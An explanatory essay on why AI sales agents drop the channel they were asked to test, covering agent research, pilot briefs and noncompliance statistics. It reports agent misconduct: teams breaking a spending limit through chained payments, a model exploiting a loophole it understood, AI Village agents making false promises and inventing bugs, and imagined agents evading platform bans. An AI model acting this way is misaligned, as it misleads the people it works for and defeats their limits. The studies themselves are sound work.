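Reinforcement learning doesn't have to discourage exploration. Ye and colleagues also trained models with one exploration attempt, scored on coverage, for every five ordinary task attempts. Qwen3-4B trained this way had a 77.2% success rate on ordinary tasks, compared with 73.9% when trained on ordinary tasks alone. Its success rate rose to 79.5% when it could explore before starting.

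Other researchers have had similar success with bonuses for variety. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) reports that such a bonus eliminated the loss of diversity that usually follows reinforcement learning. Song and colleagues rewarded rarely seen answers, much as the upper confidence bound rule favours rarely tried channels. Their simplest bonus helped in training but didn't reliably improve test results, while more refined versions improved both training and test results. The design of the reward therefore seems to matter more than the use of reinforcement learning.

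Claude Opus 4.5, the newest model that Ye and colleagues tested, is also a partial counterexample. It covered 89.5% of the list without any of their exploration training. This shows that a strong commercial model can explore thoroughly when asked to, but it doesn't prove that outcome rewards are harmless, because the model's training isn't fully public. The models that got worse were much smaller, and a firm using an agent in late 2026 would probably get something closer to Opus.

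### Targets set by the operator

Anthropic tried sales targets in the second phase of its office shop, described in *Project Vend* (2025). The shopkeeper, a Claude model nicknamed Claudius, got a manager called Seymour Cash, another agent running on the same model. Cash set goals such as "you must sell 100 items this week", and Claudius had to report back. Anthropic hadn't trained either agent specifically for shopkeeping, so the pressure to hit these targets came from the shop's setup.

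The manager, Cash, was meant partly to stop Claudius from giving so much away. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop the whole sale. It also approved Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic concluded that pressure from the manager wasn't much help and may have done harm. Making Claudius follow procedures, such as researching a product before quoting a price, worked better.

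Nobody had asked Claudius to test a channel, so the report doesn't describe channel substitution. The case shows that people give agents weekly sales targets and that a target doesn't guarantee better results. The shop got new models and tools during this phase, so the effect of the targets is hard to isolate. If Anthropic had also asked Claudius to test a new sales channel in the same week as a target, the target would have given it a reason to keep selling in the usual way.

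*EAIR* (2026), a study of risks in teams of business agents, varied the pressure more systematically. Ten models handled simulated customer contacts, with a $40 limit on total compensation per quarter. Each model ran three times under mild pressure and three times under strong pressure, which included warnings from a manager. Teams broke the limit through a series of individually permitted payments in 21 of 30 runs under mild pressure and 26 of 30 under strong pressure. They met the service standard 7.3% of the time under both.

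The difference of five runs could be chance, but the limit was clearly easy to break even under mild pressure. Agents could break it without any single payment exceeding an agent's own limit. A sales agent could ruin a pilot the same way, through a series of emails that each look reasonable.

Agents can be under pressure even without a target. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) reports that agents planning trips met fewer of the user's explicit requirements when the task got longer or their tools became unreliable, though their plans could still look workable. When an agent is asked to test the phone as a channel, using the phone is one of those requirements, but a list of new customers could make the work look successful even if the agent found them another way.

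Researchers could test the effect of targets on channel substitution by adapting *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). The benchmark has 40 scenarios, each in two versions. In one, the prompt instructs the agent to achieve a specific result. In the other, the prompt only mentions that something important depends on the result. For the dental firm, one version of the phone brief could require nine new customers, and the other could mention that the firm's investors will look at the number of new customers. A third version, with no mention of customer numbers, would show how many calls the agent makes without a target.

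If agents made many more calls in the third version, targets would be part of the cause. If they emailed just as much in all three versions, the researchers would have to look for the cause in training, access or the agents' early results.

### An agent without pay or a career

The comparison with the lemonade sellers may not hold, because they wanted money and an agent has no wages to lose or career to protect. Manso's theory partly supports this objection. If the worker finds neither the conventional method nor the new one burdensome, the worker and the employer have no conflict of interest, and the employer doesn't need to offer incentives. An agent doesn't get tired or embarrassed on the phone, so it might simply run the pilot.

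But a reward in training can change a model's behavior even if the model doesn't want it. In the example with four attempts, training makes the model more likely to switch to email. That tendency may remain when the owner hires the agent, even though there is no longer a reward.

A sales target in the prompt works differently because it is part of the agent's task. An agent told to test the phone and also to win nine customers has two goals that may conflict, and how it resolves them may depend on the wording. In Manso's case without conflict, the employer can leave incentives out. An owner who adds a two-week sales target creates a conflict again, because she cares about results long after the two weeks end.

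Some prompts make keeping the job depend on the agent's results. *CoffeeBench* (2026), a simulated coffee market, includes a test in which the agents running roasting companies get a revenue target of $20,000 and are told: "Hit it, you keep the role. Miss it, you are replaced." The prompt makes revenue the only measure that counts and leaves the method entirely to the agent. No model had earned that much without a target, so an agent might have to try something new to hit it. With an easily reachable target, the same prompt would give the agent much less reason to experiment.

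The objection is stronger for the size of the effect. Among the lemonade sellers who shared all their profits, the more risk-averse explored less and were less likely to find the school. An agent may not share that caution, so the gap between 40% and 80% isn't a reliable forecast for AI. The fixed-wage results may not carry over either. Telling an agent that sales don't count during the pilot is a bit like paying it a fixed wage, but there is no particular reason to expect the agent to keep worse records as a result, as people did.

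## Unclear success criteria and how to write a pilot brief

An agent may also switch channels because the owner never made it clear that she wanted a test. Suppose the owner of the dental software firm writes, "Try selling through podcasts this month and get us some customers." She could mean any of these:

1. Learn whether podcasts work.
2. Get customers, preferably through podcasts.
3. Get customers by any means.

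Each reading permits different actions.

| Action | Learn whether podcasts work | Get customers, preferably through podcasts | Get customers by any means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email podcast hosts to book adverts | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Email clinics while the adverts run | Only if podcasts still get a full test | Allowed | Allowed |
| Drop podcasts after a week without customers | Not allowed | Allowed if another channel looks clearly better | Allowed |
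| Skip podcasts and only email clinics | Not allowed | Allowed only if podcasts prove impractical | Allowed |
| Finish with no customers but a clear answer about podcasts | Success | Failure | Failure |

Channel substitution is only possible if the owner wants to learn whether podcasts work. If she wants customers and merely prefers to get them through podcasts, the agent has to guess how strong that preference is. For example, a podcast customer might cost $500 and an email customer $100, and she hasn't said whether she'd pay the extra $400.

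Other parts of the sentence are vague too. "Selling through podcasts" could mean buying adverts, appearing as a guest or starting a show. "Some customers" could mean two or twenty.

### When switching is a reasonable interpretation

An agent that responds to this sentence by emailing 400 clinics has a fairly good defence. The owner asked for customers, podcast hosts may take weeks to reply, and most owners would rather have customers from email than none at all.

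The defence is weaker here than for "get customers, perhaps try TikTok", because the owner put podcasts first and left out the "perhaps". She also already sells by email, so she had little reason to mention podcasts if she only wanted more email sales.

The ambiguity may excuse the emails, but not a report that hides the switch. An agent that notices the ambiguity can ask, "Do you mainly want to know whether podcasts work, or do you want customers however I can get them?" If she doesn't answer, it can still report in a sentence or two how little it did with podcasts.

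An agent may also understand what the owner meant and choose a more convenient reading. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) told models to keep as many of their possessions (such as gold rings) as possible, but also to comply with requests. A user then asked for "some" of them. In 318 of 480 trials, Llama 3.1 70B gave away exactly one. When the researchers asked it separately how many the user wanted, it always answered correctly that the user wanted more than one.

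Other models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, generally gave away more than one. All of these models are old, and they answered written scenarios rather than running a business. But the set-up resembles a pilot with a sales target, which also gives the agent a reason to prefer one interpretation. An agent in that pilot might send one email to one podcast and count that as having tried.

### How often agents ask

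Researchers usually study unclear instructions by taking a complete task, removing or blurring part of it, and watching what agents do. The tasks are mostly coding, data and office work, so the results are indirect evidence about sales pilots.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these experiments, also comes closest to the podcast sentence. It used seven versions of each of 48 tasks, such as setting permissions on a shared folder. One version was complete, and the other six made the goal, the context or the restrictions either ambiguous or missing. Five current models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and manage its context, for a total of 20,160 runs.

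With complete instructions, agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs. Success fell to 25.0% when the goal was ambiguous and 12.5% when it was missing. These scores underrate agents that asked questions, because nobody replied and some runs failed while the agent was sensibly waiting.

Most agents didn't ask, though. In three of the harnesses, they asked in about 9% to 11% of runs with unclear instructions, and in the fourth, in 26.6%. The same model could therefore behave quite differently in two products.

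Agents were also 18.7 percentage points less likely to ask about an ambiguous goal than a missing one. GLM-5.3, running in the coding product Codex, left some tasks unfinished without breaking any rules. It had asked a question in about half of these tasks when the goal was missing, but in only about a tenth when the goal was ambiguous. The podcast sentence is ambiguous, so an agent could easily take it for a complete instruction.

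*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in its comparison of ways to remove information. A vague phrase such as "the file" often led agents to make confident but wrong assumptions, whereas deleting the detail could make the gap easier to notice. One of the paper's examples of an unclear goal is "Launch the campaign", which gives no measure of success.

In one study, agents worked on 285 incomplete tasks and could ask a simulated user questions. How often they asked ranged from 0% of attempts for Gemini 3 Flash on coding tasks to 97% for GPT-5.2 on tasks that required various software tools. Differences that large make it hard to give a general rate for how often agents guess.

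The wording of a prompt can change how often an agent asks for missing information. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave coding agents either a full description of a software bug or a summary with important details missing. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask in 44% of the cases that needed a question when the prompt merely allowed questions, and in 18% when the prompt described them as critical to success. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under either prompt.

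Anthropic reports that it puts Claude in ambiguous situations during training and rewards it for pausing instead of assuming. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of real use, the coding agent Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic cautions that the agent may still be stopping at the wrong moments. A sales instruction can be simple to carry out but unclear, so asking more on complex tasks may not help much with the podcast sentence.

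### What asking does to results

Asking for missing information usually helps an agent, provided someone answers. Claude Opus 4.5 could solve all 100 of the tool-use tasks in LHAW when the instructions were complete, counting a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. When information was missing, it solved 47%, or 78% if it could ask a simulated user.

Pu and colleagues also varied what they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 about the user. When the prompt described someone sitting with the agent and waiting to help, it asked 266 questions across 300 attempts, and being able to ask raised its average score by 25.6 points. When the prompt described a busy executive who shouldn't be disturbed, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. An owner who writes "I'm busy, just get on with it" may get fewer questions and worse work.

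An answer can also arrive too late. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) withheld part of the instructions and supplied it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the expected number of actions. The table shows their results for tool-use tasks in which the goal was missing. A task again counts as solved if one of three attempts succeeded.

| When the agent learned the goal | Tasks solved |
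|---|---|
| At the start | 80% |
| After 10% of the work | 78% |
| After 30% | 50% |
| After 50% | 44% |
| After 70% | 39% |
| Never | 40% |

These tasks took just 6 to 20 actions, and the comparison covers only 18 combinations of task and model. On coding tasks, agents that learned the goal after 90% of the work still solved 71%, while agents that never learned it solved 46%. Late clarification would probably help a podcast pilot if the owner still had money for adverts, but the agent couldn't take back emails it had already sent.

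Without prompting, agents tended to ask for clarification late, if at all. Gulati and colleagues studied 300 sessions of simulated office work with incomplete instructions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

One remedy is to require the agent to ask questions. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues made agents question a simulated user, every model fixed more bugs than it did without the questions, up to 74% more. *SWE-Clar* (2026), another test of coding agents, has a separate question stage where the agent can look through the client's materials but can't start building. The dental firm's owner could do the same by telling the agent to send its questions before it contacts any podcast.

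She should expect more questions later, because some gaps show up only during the work. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) hid three to five such gaps in each of 300 coding and database tasks. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. In a podcast pilot, the agent might discover in the second week that only one podcast for dentists takes adverts.

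Even agents that could explore often asked too little. Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks with full information but only 39.3% when it had to decide for itself what to ask. On the coding tasks, no model solved more than 9.4% when it had to ask. The researchers designed the tasks so that an agent failed if it missed a single gap, which is stricter than most real work. They also trained a smaller model to ask better questions, and it solved more tasks.

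The simulated users in these studies already had the missing information. A real owner may not have decided whether she wants to learn if podcasts work or to get more customers, and the agent's question may prompt her to decide.

### The sentence rewritten as a brief

If the owner wants to learn whether podcasts work, she could replace her sentence with the brief below.

| Item | Wording | What it settles |
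|---|---|---|
| Question | Find out whether podcast adverts look worth continuing, at a cost of no more than $600 per new clinic. Customers are welcome, but I mainly want an answer. | Whether she wants an answer or customers |
| Target channel | Adverts read by the host, on podcasts mainly for dentists or practice managers. | What "selling through podcasts" means |
| Minimum exposure | At least 18,000 downloads of episodes with our advert, across at least three podcasts. | How much effort counts as trying |
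| Budget | Up to $2,000, for podcast adverts only. | Whether money can move to another channel |
| Duration | Book the adverts this month and run the last one by the end of next month. Count sign-ups for two more weeks. | Whether "this month" applies to the bookings, the adverts or the customers |
| Other channels | Use email to book adverts and to answer listeners who write to us. Don't pitch to clinics by email. | Which emails support the test and which replace it |
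| Stopping rule | Stop when you reach the minimum exposure, the budget runs out or I tell you to. Don't stop because early adverts bring no customers. | Whether a slow start is a reason to give up |
| If blocked | If fewer than three podcasts have agreed by day 10, tell me and wait for my answer. Don't contact any podcast more than twice or open extra accounts. | Whether a refusal permits a switch, and how hard to push |
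| Result | Report that podcasts look worth continuing, that they don't, or that they could not be tested. Any of these is acceptable. | Whether the agent fails if it can't run the test |

The minimum exposure comes from a short calculation. Suppose a new clinic brings the firm $600 in profit and adverts cost $100 per 1,000 downloads. Podcasts then break even if one download in 6,000 wins a clinic. The chance that a break-even channel wins no clinics after n downloads is

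(1 − 1/6000)ⁿ

This falls to about 5% at 18,000 downloads, which cost $1,800. If the adverts bring in nobody by then, the owner can be fairly confident that podcasts don't pay at this price.

The $1,800 is three times the profit from one clinic, and it wouldn't change if adverts cost more. At $200 per 1,000 downloads, podcast adverts would have to bring in one clinic per 3,000 downloads to break even, so 9,000 downloads would be enough for the test. An owner who knows what a customer is worth can therefore estimate the cost of a basic test before she knows the advert prices.

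A break-even channel would win between one and six clinics about 92% of the time, so a result of two or four gives only a rough idea of the cost per customer. If she needs a more precise figure, she has to buy more adverts.

The brief names the audience because an agent could otherwise reach 18,000 downloads with cheap adverts on podcasts that no dentist listens to. It also makes "could not be tested" an acceptable result. Without that option, an agent that can't book enough adverts might present a weak test as a proper one, or email clinics to have customers to report.

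The instruction about being blocked is probably the one an agent is most likely to get wrong. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) tested agents on 516 tasks that required them to handle unclear requests, report impossible ones or get approval. The best system succeeded on 48.6% of them, so the owner should check the bookings herself on day 10, even if she has heard nothing.

This brief takes longer to write than one sentence, but the agent can draft it. The owner could send her original sentence, ask for a brief with these nine items, and correct the draft before the agent starts the pilot.

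### Instructions and enforcement

An agent can ignore the instructions in the brief, but the owner can enforce some of them. She could give the agent a payment card that works only for podcast adverts and an email account that can write only to approved podcasts. The simplest option may be to keep the list of clinics from the agent.

Clear instructions can be effective without enforcement. In AM-Bench, agents kept to the restrictions in 98.7% of runs when the instructions were complete. Compliance fell to 46.6% when the restrictions were ambiguous and to 4.7% when Huang and colleagues left them out. In the last case the agents weren't disobeying, since nobody had told them the rules, but they finished about as many tasks as before. An owner who forgets to rule out sales emails might therefore see nothing wrong in the results.

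Judging by the vague rules, "focus on podcasts" would probably also work less well than "don't pitch to clinics by email". But Huang and colleagues stopped each run after five minutes, and an agent has far more chances to break a rule during a pilot of several weeks. The complaints about ignored instructions that Mittal and colleagues collected also suggest that the 98.7% may be too high for longer work.

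Some enforcement is already common. Anthropic estimates that 80% of tool actions through its API come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval.

Enforcement has limits too. Taking away the clinic list stops the emails but doesn't make the agent buy adverts, and the agent could still spend the month rewriting the script. A complete ban on email would also stop it from booking podcasts. The owner probably still needs the written brief, with enforcement for the one or two rules the agent can't break without ruining the test.

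### What the restrictions cost

A restricted pilot can lose sales. In the original phone example, email brought in nine customers in two weeks. At $600 each, they were worth $5,400, three times the cost of the podcast adverts. If nobody sends emails during the pilot, the lost sales could be its largest expense.

The firm can avoid much of this loss by having a second agent handle email. A small firm would struggle to hire a second salesperson for a few weeks, but it can run another copy of an agent fairly cheaply. The second agent should record which clinics it contacts, since some of them may also hear the adverts.

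If podcasts don't work, the owner will also have spent $1,800 on adverts to find that out. She could stop after 6,000 downloads and save $1,200, but a break-even channel would have about a 37% chance of winning no customers by then. The shorter test makes sense if she would only continue with a much better channel, such as one that wins a clinic per 2,000 downloads. With a channel that good, 6,000 downloads leave the same 5% risk of seeing no customers.

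The worst harm may be to other people. An agent that has only one channel and a minimum target might keep trying after being refused. It could write to podcast hosts every day, post adverts as listener reviews or open new accounts when a site bans the old one. The large number of comments Claude Opus posted on ClawPrint shows how much one agent can post. Hosts treated this way are unlikely to work with the firm later, and the owner may not find out why.

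This is why the brief limits how often the agent can contact each podcast. If a pilot needs access to a platform that bans agents, the owner should accept that the agent can't run the test and consider running it herself.

### When to let the agent switch

The test is worth running only if its result could change what the owner does. If she can't afford podcast adverts after this month whatever the result, she doesn't need to know whether they work. The same is true if she needs money for next month's wages and any customer will do. In either case, she should tell the agent to get customers by any permitted means, with podcast adverts as one option.

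Suppose email wins four customers a week, and a week is enough to tell whether podcasts do better.

| What the agent does for four weeks | Customers if podcasts win one a week | Customers if podcasts win six a week |
|---|---|---|
| Uses podcasts only | 4 | 24 |
| Uses email only | 16 | 16 |
| Tries podcasts for a week, then uses the better channel | 13 | 24 |

The agent that can switch loses three customers if podcasts are poor and gains eight if they are good. A pilot restricted to podcasts would lose twelve in the poor case.

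Adverts on real podcasts may take more than a week to show results, and an agent that is allowed to switch channels may go back to email too soon. The owner should accept that risk if she cares more about revenue than about finding out whether podcasts work. But she should still ask the agent to report spending and new customers for each channel, so that nobody later mistakes a few days of adverts for a proper test of the channel.

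She can also combine the two by telling the agent to complete the podcast test, then spend any remaining money wherever it brings in the most customers. If the agent then switched to email, that wouldn't be channel substitution.

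## What substitution does to the experiment

The dental firm's first pilot had no comparison. The agent contacted some clinics, and the owner looked at the responses. A seller with a longer list can learn more by splitting it at random.

Suppose a seller has a list of 2,000 firms, and that 6% of firms would buy after a phone call and 2% after an email. A script assigns 1,000 firms to a phone group and 1,000 to an email group, and the agent's brief is to pitch to each firm once, through its group's channel. If the agent follows the brief, the phone group yields 60 customers and the email group 20, a gap of four percentage points.

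To judge whether luck could explain a gap, researchers divide it by its standard error, which is roughly how much the gap would vary if they repeated the experiment:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' conversion rates and n is the number of firms in each group. By convention, a difference with a z above 1.96 is considered unlikely to be luck. The full phone test gives a z of about 4.6, so the seller would have a clear answer.

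### Phoning only a fifth of the list

Noncompliance occurs when units assigned to a treatment don't receive it. In a drug trial, the patient usually decides whether to take the pill, but in a channel pilot the agent decides for the firms, which may never know that they were supposed to get a call. *Dealing With Design Failures in Randomized Field Experiments* (1995), a paper for criminologists, names treatment dilution and treatment migration as common failures. Migration means that some of the treatment reaches the group not assigned to it. Channel substitution is a severe kind of dilution, in which the treatment group gets too little of the treatment.

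Suppose the agent phones a random 200 firms in the phone group and emails the other 800. The calls bring in 12 customers and the emails 16, so the phone group converts at 2.8%. The gap with the email group shrinks from 4 percentage points to 0.8, and z falls from 4.6 to 1.2. Calls still convert at three times the rate of emails, but the seller can no longer detect the difference by comparing the two groups.

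Intention-to-treat analysis compares the groups as assigned, regardless of what each firm actually received. This keeps the benefit of the random split, because both groups still contain the same mix of firms. A gap of 0.8 points estimates what the seller gains by telling this agent to phone 1,000 firms, which is useful if she plans to keep giving the same agent that instruction. But it is far too low as an estimate of the effect of actual phone calls, which she needs to know to decide whether to hire a phone team.

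The damage grows quickly as the share of calls falls. The table assumes that the agent always picks the firms to call at random. A gap is detectable if its z is above 1.96.

| Share of phone group called | Gap in points | z | Chance of detecting the gap | Firms needed per group for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.0 | 4.6 | Over 99% | About 370 |
| 80% | 3.2 | 3.9 | 97% | About 530 |
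| 50% | 2.0 | 2.6 | 75% | About 1,140 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 1.2 | 22% | About 5,740 |

An agent that phones 80% of the list does little harm, but if it phones only 20%, the seller will miss a result about four times out of five that she would otherwise almost certainly have found. She could make up for this with a longer list, but she would need 5,740 firms, and phoning 20% of them takes about 1,150 calls. If the agent had phoned everyone in the phone group, 370 calls would have been enough.

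### Recovering the effect of a call

The seller can correct the size of the estimate. Let c be the share of the phone group that the agent called. The email group contains the same kinds of firms in the same proportions, including those the agent would have called if they had been in the phone group. The two groups therefore differ only by the effect of the calls on that share:

gap between groups = c × effect of a call

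Dividing 0.8 points by 0.2 gives 4 points, which is the true effect.

The division also multiplies the standard error by five, from about 0.7 points to about 3.4. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 10.7 points, so the calls could have lost customers, or won them at several times the rate of email. With full delivery, the interval would have run from 2.3 to 5.7. The z-score is still 1.2, because the division changes the gap and its standard error by the same factor.

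If the agent had said at the start that it could make only 200 calls, the script could have put 200 firms in the phone group and 1,800 in the email group. The same number of calls would then have given a z of about 2.3. Much of the loss therefore comes from grouping the firms that were called with firms that were supposed to be called but weren't.

Angrist, Imbens and Rubin (1996), in *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables*, worked out when this division gives the effect of a treatment. They called the units that take the treatment if assigned to it, and otherwise don't, compliers. The result of the division is the average effect on compliers, also known as the local average treatment effect. For the phone test, their conditions are:

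1. Chance alone decides which group each firm joins.
2. One firm's group doesn't affect another firm's decision to buy.
3. A firm's group affects its decision only by changing whether it gets a call.
4. Firms in the phone group are more likely to get a call.
5. No firm gets a call only because it is in the email group.

The first condition fails if the agent splits the list itself and puts the bigger firms in the phone group. The second could fail if two clinics share an owner. The fifth fails if a clinic in the email group gets a call because it replies asking for one, but would have got no call in the phone group. The seller can rule this out by forbidding calls to the email group.

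The third condition, the exclusion restriction, is the easiest for an agent to break. It holds in the example because the 800 uncalled firms got the same email as the email group. Suppose instead that the agent had stopped after 200 calls and never contacted the other 800 firms, and that no firm buys without a pitch. The phone group would have converted at 1.2%, which is 0.8 points below the email group. Dividing by 0.2 would give an estimated effect of −4 points, even though a call actually beats an email by 4 points.

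Extra emails also distort the estimate. If the agent sends those 800 firms a second email and raises their conversion rate to 3%, the phone group wins 36 customers. The gap becomes 1.6 points, and the division gives an effect of 8 points, twice the true effect. So the seller needs to know how many firms got calls and what the others received.

Even when every condition holds, the estimate applies only to the firms the agent would call. In the example, those firms were a random sample of the list, so they represent all of it. If the agent had called only clinics with a direct line to the dentist, the estimate would apply only to clinics like those.

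### Choosing whom to call

An agent may have good commercial reasons not to choose firms at random. It might start with those that have opened earlier emails or looked at the pricing page, as a human salesperson would.

Suppose calls are no better than emails, and the agent phones the 200 warmest firms in the phone group. Those firms convert at 6% through either channel, while the other 800 convert at 1%. The email group also contains about 200 warm firms, which nobody singled out.

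| | Calls help, and the agent phones a random 200 | Calls don't help, and the agent phones the warmest 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Phoned firms in the phone group | 12 of 200 (6%) | 12 of 200 (6%) |
| Emailed firms in the phone group | 16 of 800 (2%) | 8 of 800 (1%) |
| Whole phone group | 28 of 1,000 | 20 of 1,000 |
| Email group | 20 of 1,000 | 20 of 1,000 |
| True advantage of a call | 4 points | None |

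The agent can truthfully report 12 customers from 200 calls in both cases. If it phoned the warmest firms, comparing phoned with emailed firms in the phone group shows a gain of 5 points with a z of 2.9, which would pass the usual significance test. None of this gain is real, and a longer list would only make it look more certain.

The error has a simple structure:

phoned minus emailed = effect of a call + difference that already existed

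The second term is 5 points for the warmest firms and zero for 200 firms chosen at random. It is negative when an agent phones only firms that have ignored its emails, which makes the phone look worse than it is.

Intention-to-treat analysis avoids this error because the warm firms are in both groups. Each group has 20 customers, so the analysis correctly estimates no effect. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect*, a guide from a research network on governance, also warns against comparing people who got a treatment with people who didn't, because those who failed to comply are probably not a random subset.

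Comparing phoned firms with emailed firms that look similar can be badly misleading, as an experiment on a real phone channel shows. *Comparing Experimental and Matching Methods Using a Large-Scale Voter Mobilization Experiment* (Arceneaux, Gerber and Green, 2005) studied calls reminding people in Iowa and Michigan to vote in the 2002 midterm elections. The phone group had 59,972 people, and the control group, which got no calls, had 1,845,348. The callers reached 25,043 people, or 42% of the phone group, counting only those who listened to the script and answered its closing question.

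When the researchers compared the groups as randomly assigned and corrected for the share of people reached, the calls had no detectable effect on turnout. They then ignored the random assignment and matched people who had been reached with people who hadn't, based on past voting, age, sex, household size and location. They found an exact match for more than 90% of the people reached. In this comparison, the calls appeared to have a large and statistically significant effect.

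People who answer the phone and listen to a stranger's reminder to vote are probably more likely to vote anyway, for reasons the voter records didn't capture. The experiment also used two calling companies, one of which made fewer attempts to reach people. Matching made that company look substantially more effective, but comparing people by assignment showed no significant difference between the two companies.

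These results apply fairly well to a sales pilot, because unanswered calls are a problem there too. In the voting experiment, however, selection depended largely on who answered the phone. If an agent instead chooses firms by a rule it records, such as visits to the price page, a seller could compare firms with equal numbers of visits. But the recorded reason may not be the agent's whole reason, and few sellers know as much about their prospects as these researchers knew about voters. Arceneaux and colleagues also caution that matching failed in this application but may work in others.

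### Phoning nobody

If the agent emails all 2,000 firms, both groups convert at about 2%. The share of firms called is zero, so the division is undefined. The groups can still be compared by assignment, but the result is a comparison between two groups that were both emailed.

By luck alone, the phone group will win at least five more customers than the email group about 24% of the time. The agent could then accurately report that "the phone group won 25 customers and the email group won 20," even though phone calls had no effect on either number.

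Making only a few calls is barely better than making none. With six calls, as in the dental pilot, the estimate from the division would have a standard error of about 105 percentage points, so the confidence interval would cover every possible effect, from losing every sale to winning every firm.

Researchers who evaluate health and social programmes have long known about this problem. *Systematic evaluation of implementation fidelity of complex interventions* (Hasson, 2010) cites Dobson and Cook's 1980 study of a programme for ex-offenders. Only one participant in twenty had received the programme as described, so the results couldn't show whether it worked. If such a programme kept 20 in 100 of the people who received it out of prison, it would appear to help only one in 100 participants, and an evaluator would probably conclude that it had failed.

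Blaming a programme for a poor result when nobody delivered it properly is called a type III error. The name follows on from type I and type II errors in statistics, which are finding an effect that doesn't exist and missing one that does. The dental firm's owner would make a type III error if she concluded from six calls without a sale that selling by phone doesn't work.

Better delivery tends to go with better results. *A conceptual framework for implementation fidelity* describes a parent training programme that improved parenting significantly where staff followed it closely, and much less where they didn't. This doesn't prove that better delivery caused the better results, since staff who follow a programme closely may also be better at other things. Even so, anyone judging the programme would want to know how much of it people had received.

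Hasson also describes several measures that help define exposure. "Dose delivered" is how much of the programme the staff provided, "dose received" is how much the participants took part in, and "reach" is the share of the intended audience that participated. For a phone pilot, these could be calls made, conversations held and the share of the list that heard a pitch. An agent that leaves 1,000 voicemails has delivered a large dose, but the clinics may have received almost none of it.

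### A missing treatment in the AI Village

The AI Village has run an experiment without a treatment. Staff asked six agents to design, run and write up an experiment on human subjects within two weeks. Tekofsky reports in *Research Robots* that the agents chose to study how much people trust AI recommendations.

Claude Opus 4.1 proposed an experiment with 90 conditions and 126 participants. AI Digest's *Design, run and write up a human subjects experiment*, another of the machine-written stories, describes a design with three factors, two with three versions each and one with two. That makes 18 combinations, and five scenarios for each would account for the 90 conditions. With 126 participants, each combination would have had seven people.

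The agents lacked the means to run the experiment they had planned. Claude 3.7 Sonnet imagined rooms, human experimenters and time slots, and the plans promised payment, confidentiality and ethics approval. Staff worried that this would mislead participants, so they stepped in and asked for a design without these elements. They also reminded the agents that Twitter, email and human helpers were available for finding participants.

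Opus then built a survey on Typeform, a website for online forms, and staff paid for a bigger account. Three agents, including Opus, tested the survey. Opus tried to calculate statistics from their three responses and decided that the sample was biased because everyone was young and had chosen not to give a gender.

3.7 Sonnet handled most of the recruitment. It ran a large email campaign, mostly to addresses it had made up, and then posted on Twitter. Gemini 2.5 Pro was banned from LinkedIn, Reddit and Twitter. o3 tried to join Hacker News but failed an audio CAPTCHA, and spent most of the two weeks recording software bugs that didn't exist. GPT-5 made a more sensible survey than Opus's, but it also contained false promises, and GPT-5 never shared it.

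The 39 people who answered the survey all got the same questions. According to AI Digest, the survey asked for the last digit of each person's birth year so that the agents could use it to assign people to the 18 combinations, but nobody built the assignment step. Opus discovered this on the last day, when it exported the data and found no record of any assignment.

This was a lost treatment, not channel substitution. The agents had no fallback channel, and their switch from other platforms to email and Twitter affected how they looked for participants, not what the experiment tested. For the analysis, though, it was at least as bad as phoning nobody. An agent that emails all 2,000 firms leaves two random groups, and the seller could still phone one of them. The survey had no groups to compare, so more participants wouldn't have helped.

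The agents could see that their survey worked and that the number of responses was growing, though still short of 126. This progress did not depend on whether the treatment existed. Checking the three test responses for a column recording which version each person had seen would have exposed the mistake before anyone outside took part.

The agents disclosed the failure, and Gemini's final report described the experiment's errors in detail. Tekofsky adds that students running their first experiment often make similar mistakes. This one case shows that agents can leave out the part of a study that makes it an experiment, even when they design the rest competently.

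### Sales that get the wrong credit

A pilot with plenty of calls can still mislead the seller if she credits sales to the wrong channel. A clinic might receive an email on Monday and a call on Thursday, then sign up during the call. Many sales systems credit the last contact, so the call gets credit for the sale even if the clinic had already decided to sign up.

The online marketplace eBay had this problem with search adverts. It paid search engines to show adverts to people who searched for certain words, and many who clicked then bought something. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, tested what happened without the adverts.

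The researchers began with adverts on searches that included the name "eBay". When the company stopped buying these adverts on one search engine, people clicked on the free link to eBay instead, and the site kept 99.5% of the traffic. eBay had been paying for these visits and crediting them to the adverts, but almost all of them would have happened anyway.

In randomly chosen parts of the United States, the researchers switched off eBay's adverts for searches that didn't name the company, then compared sales there with sales elsewhere. A simple analysis of eBay's spending and sales would have put the return on the adverts at more than 4,100%. The experiment's estimate was −63% (95% confidence interval −124% to −3%), a loss of 63 cents on every dollar spent.

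The adverts did attract new and infrequent customers, but most of the money went on clicks by regular customers, who bought just as much without the adverts. A little-known software firm might get much more from the same adverts, because it has few regular customers and can't count on clinics to search for its name. It would still face the same measurement problem, since a record of who clicked and then bought can't show who would have bought anyway.

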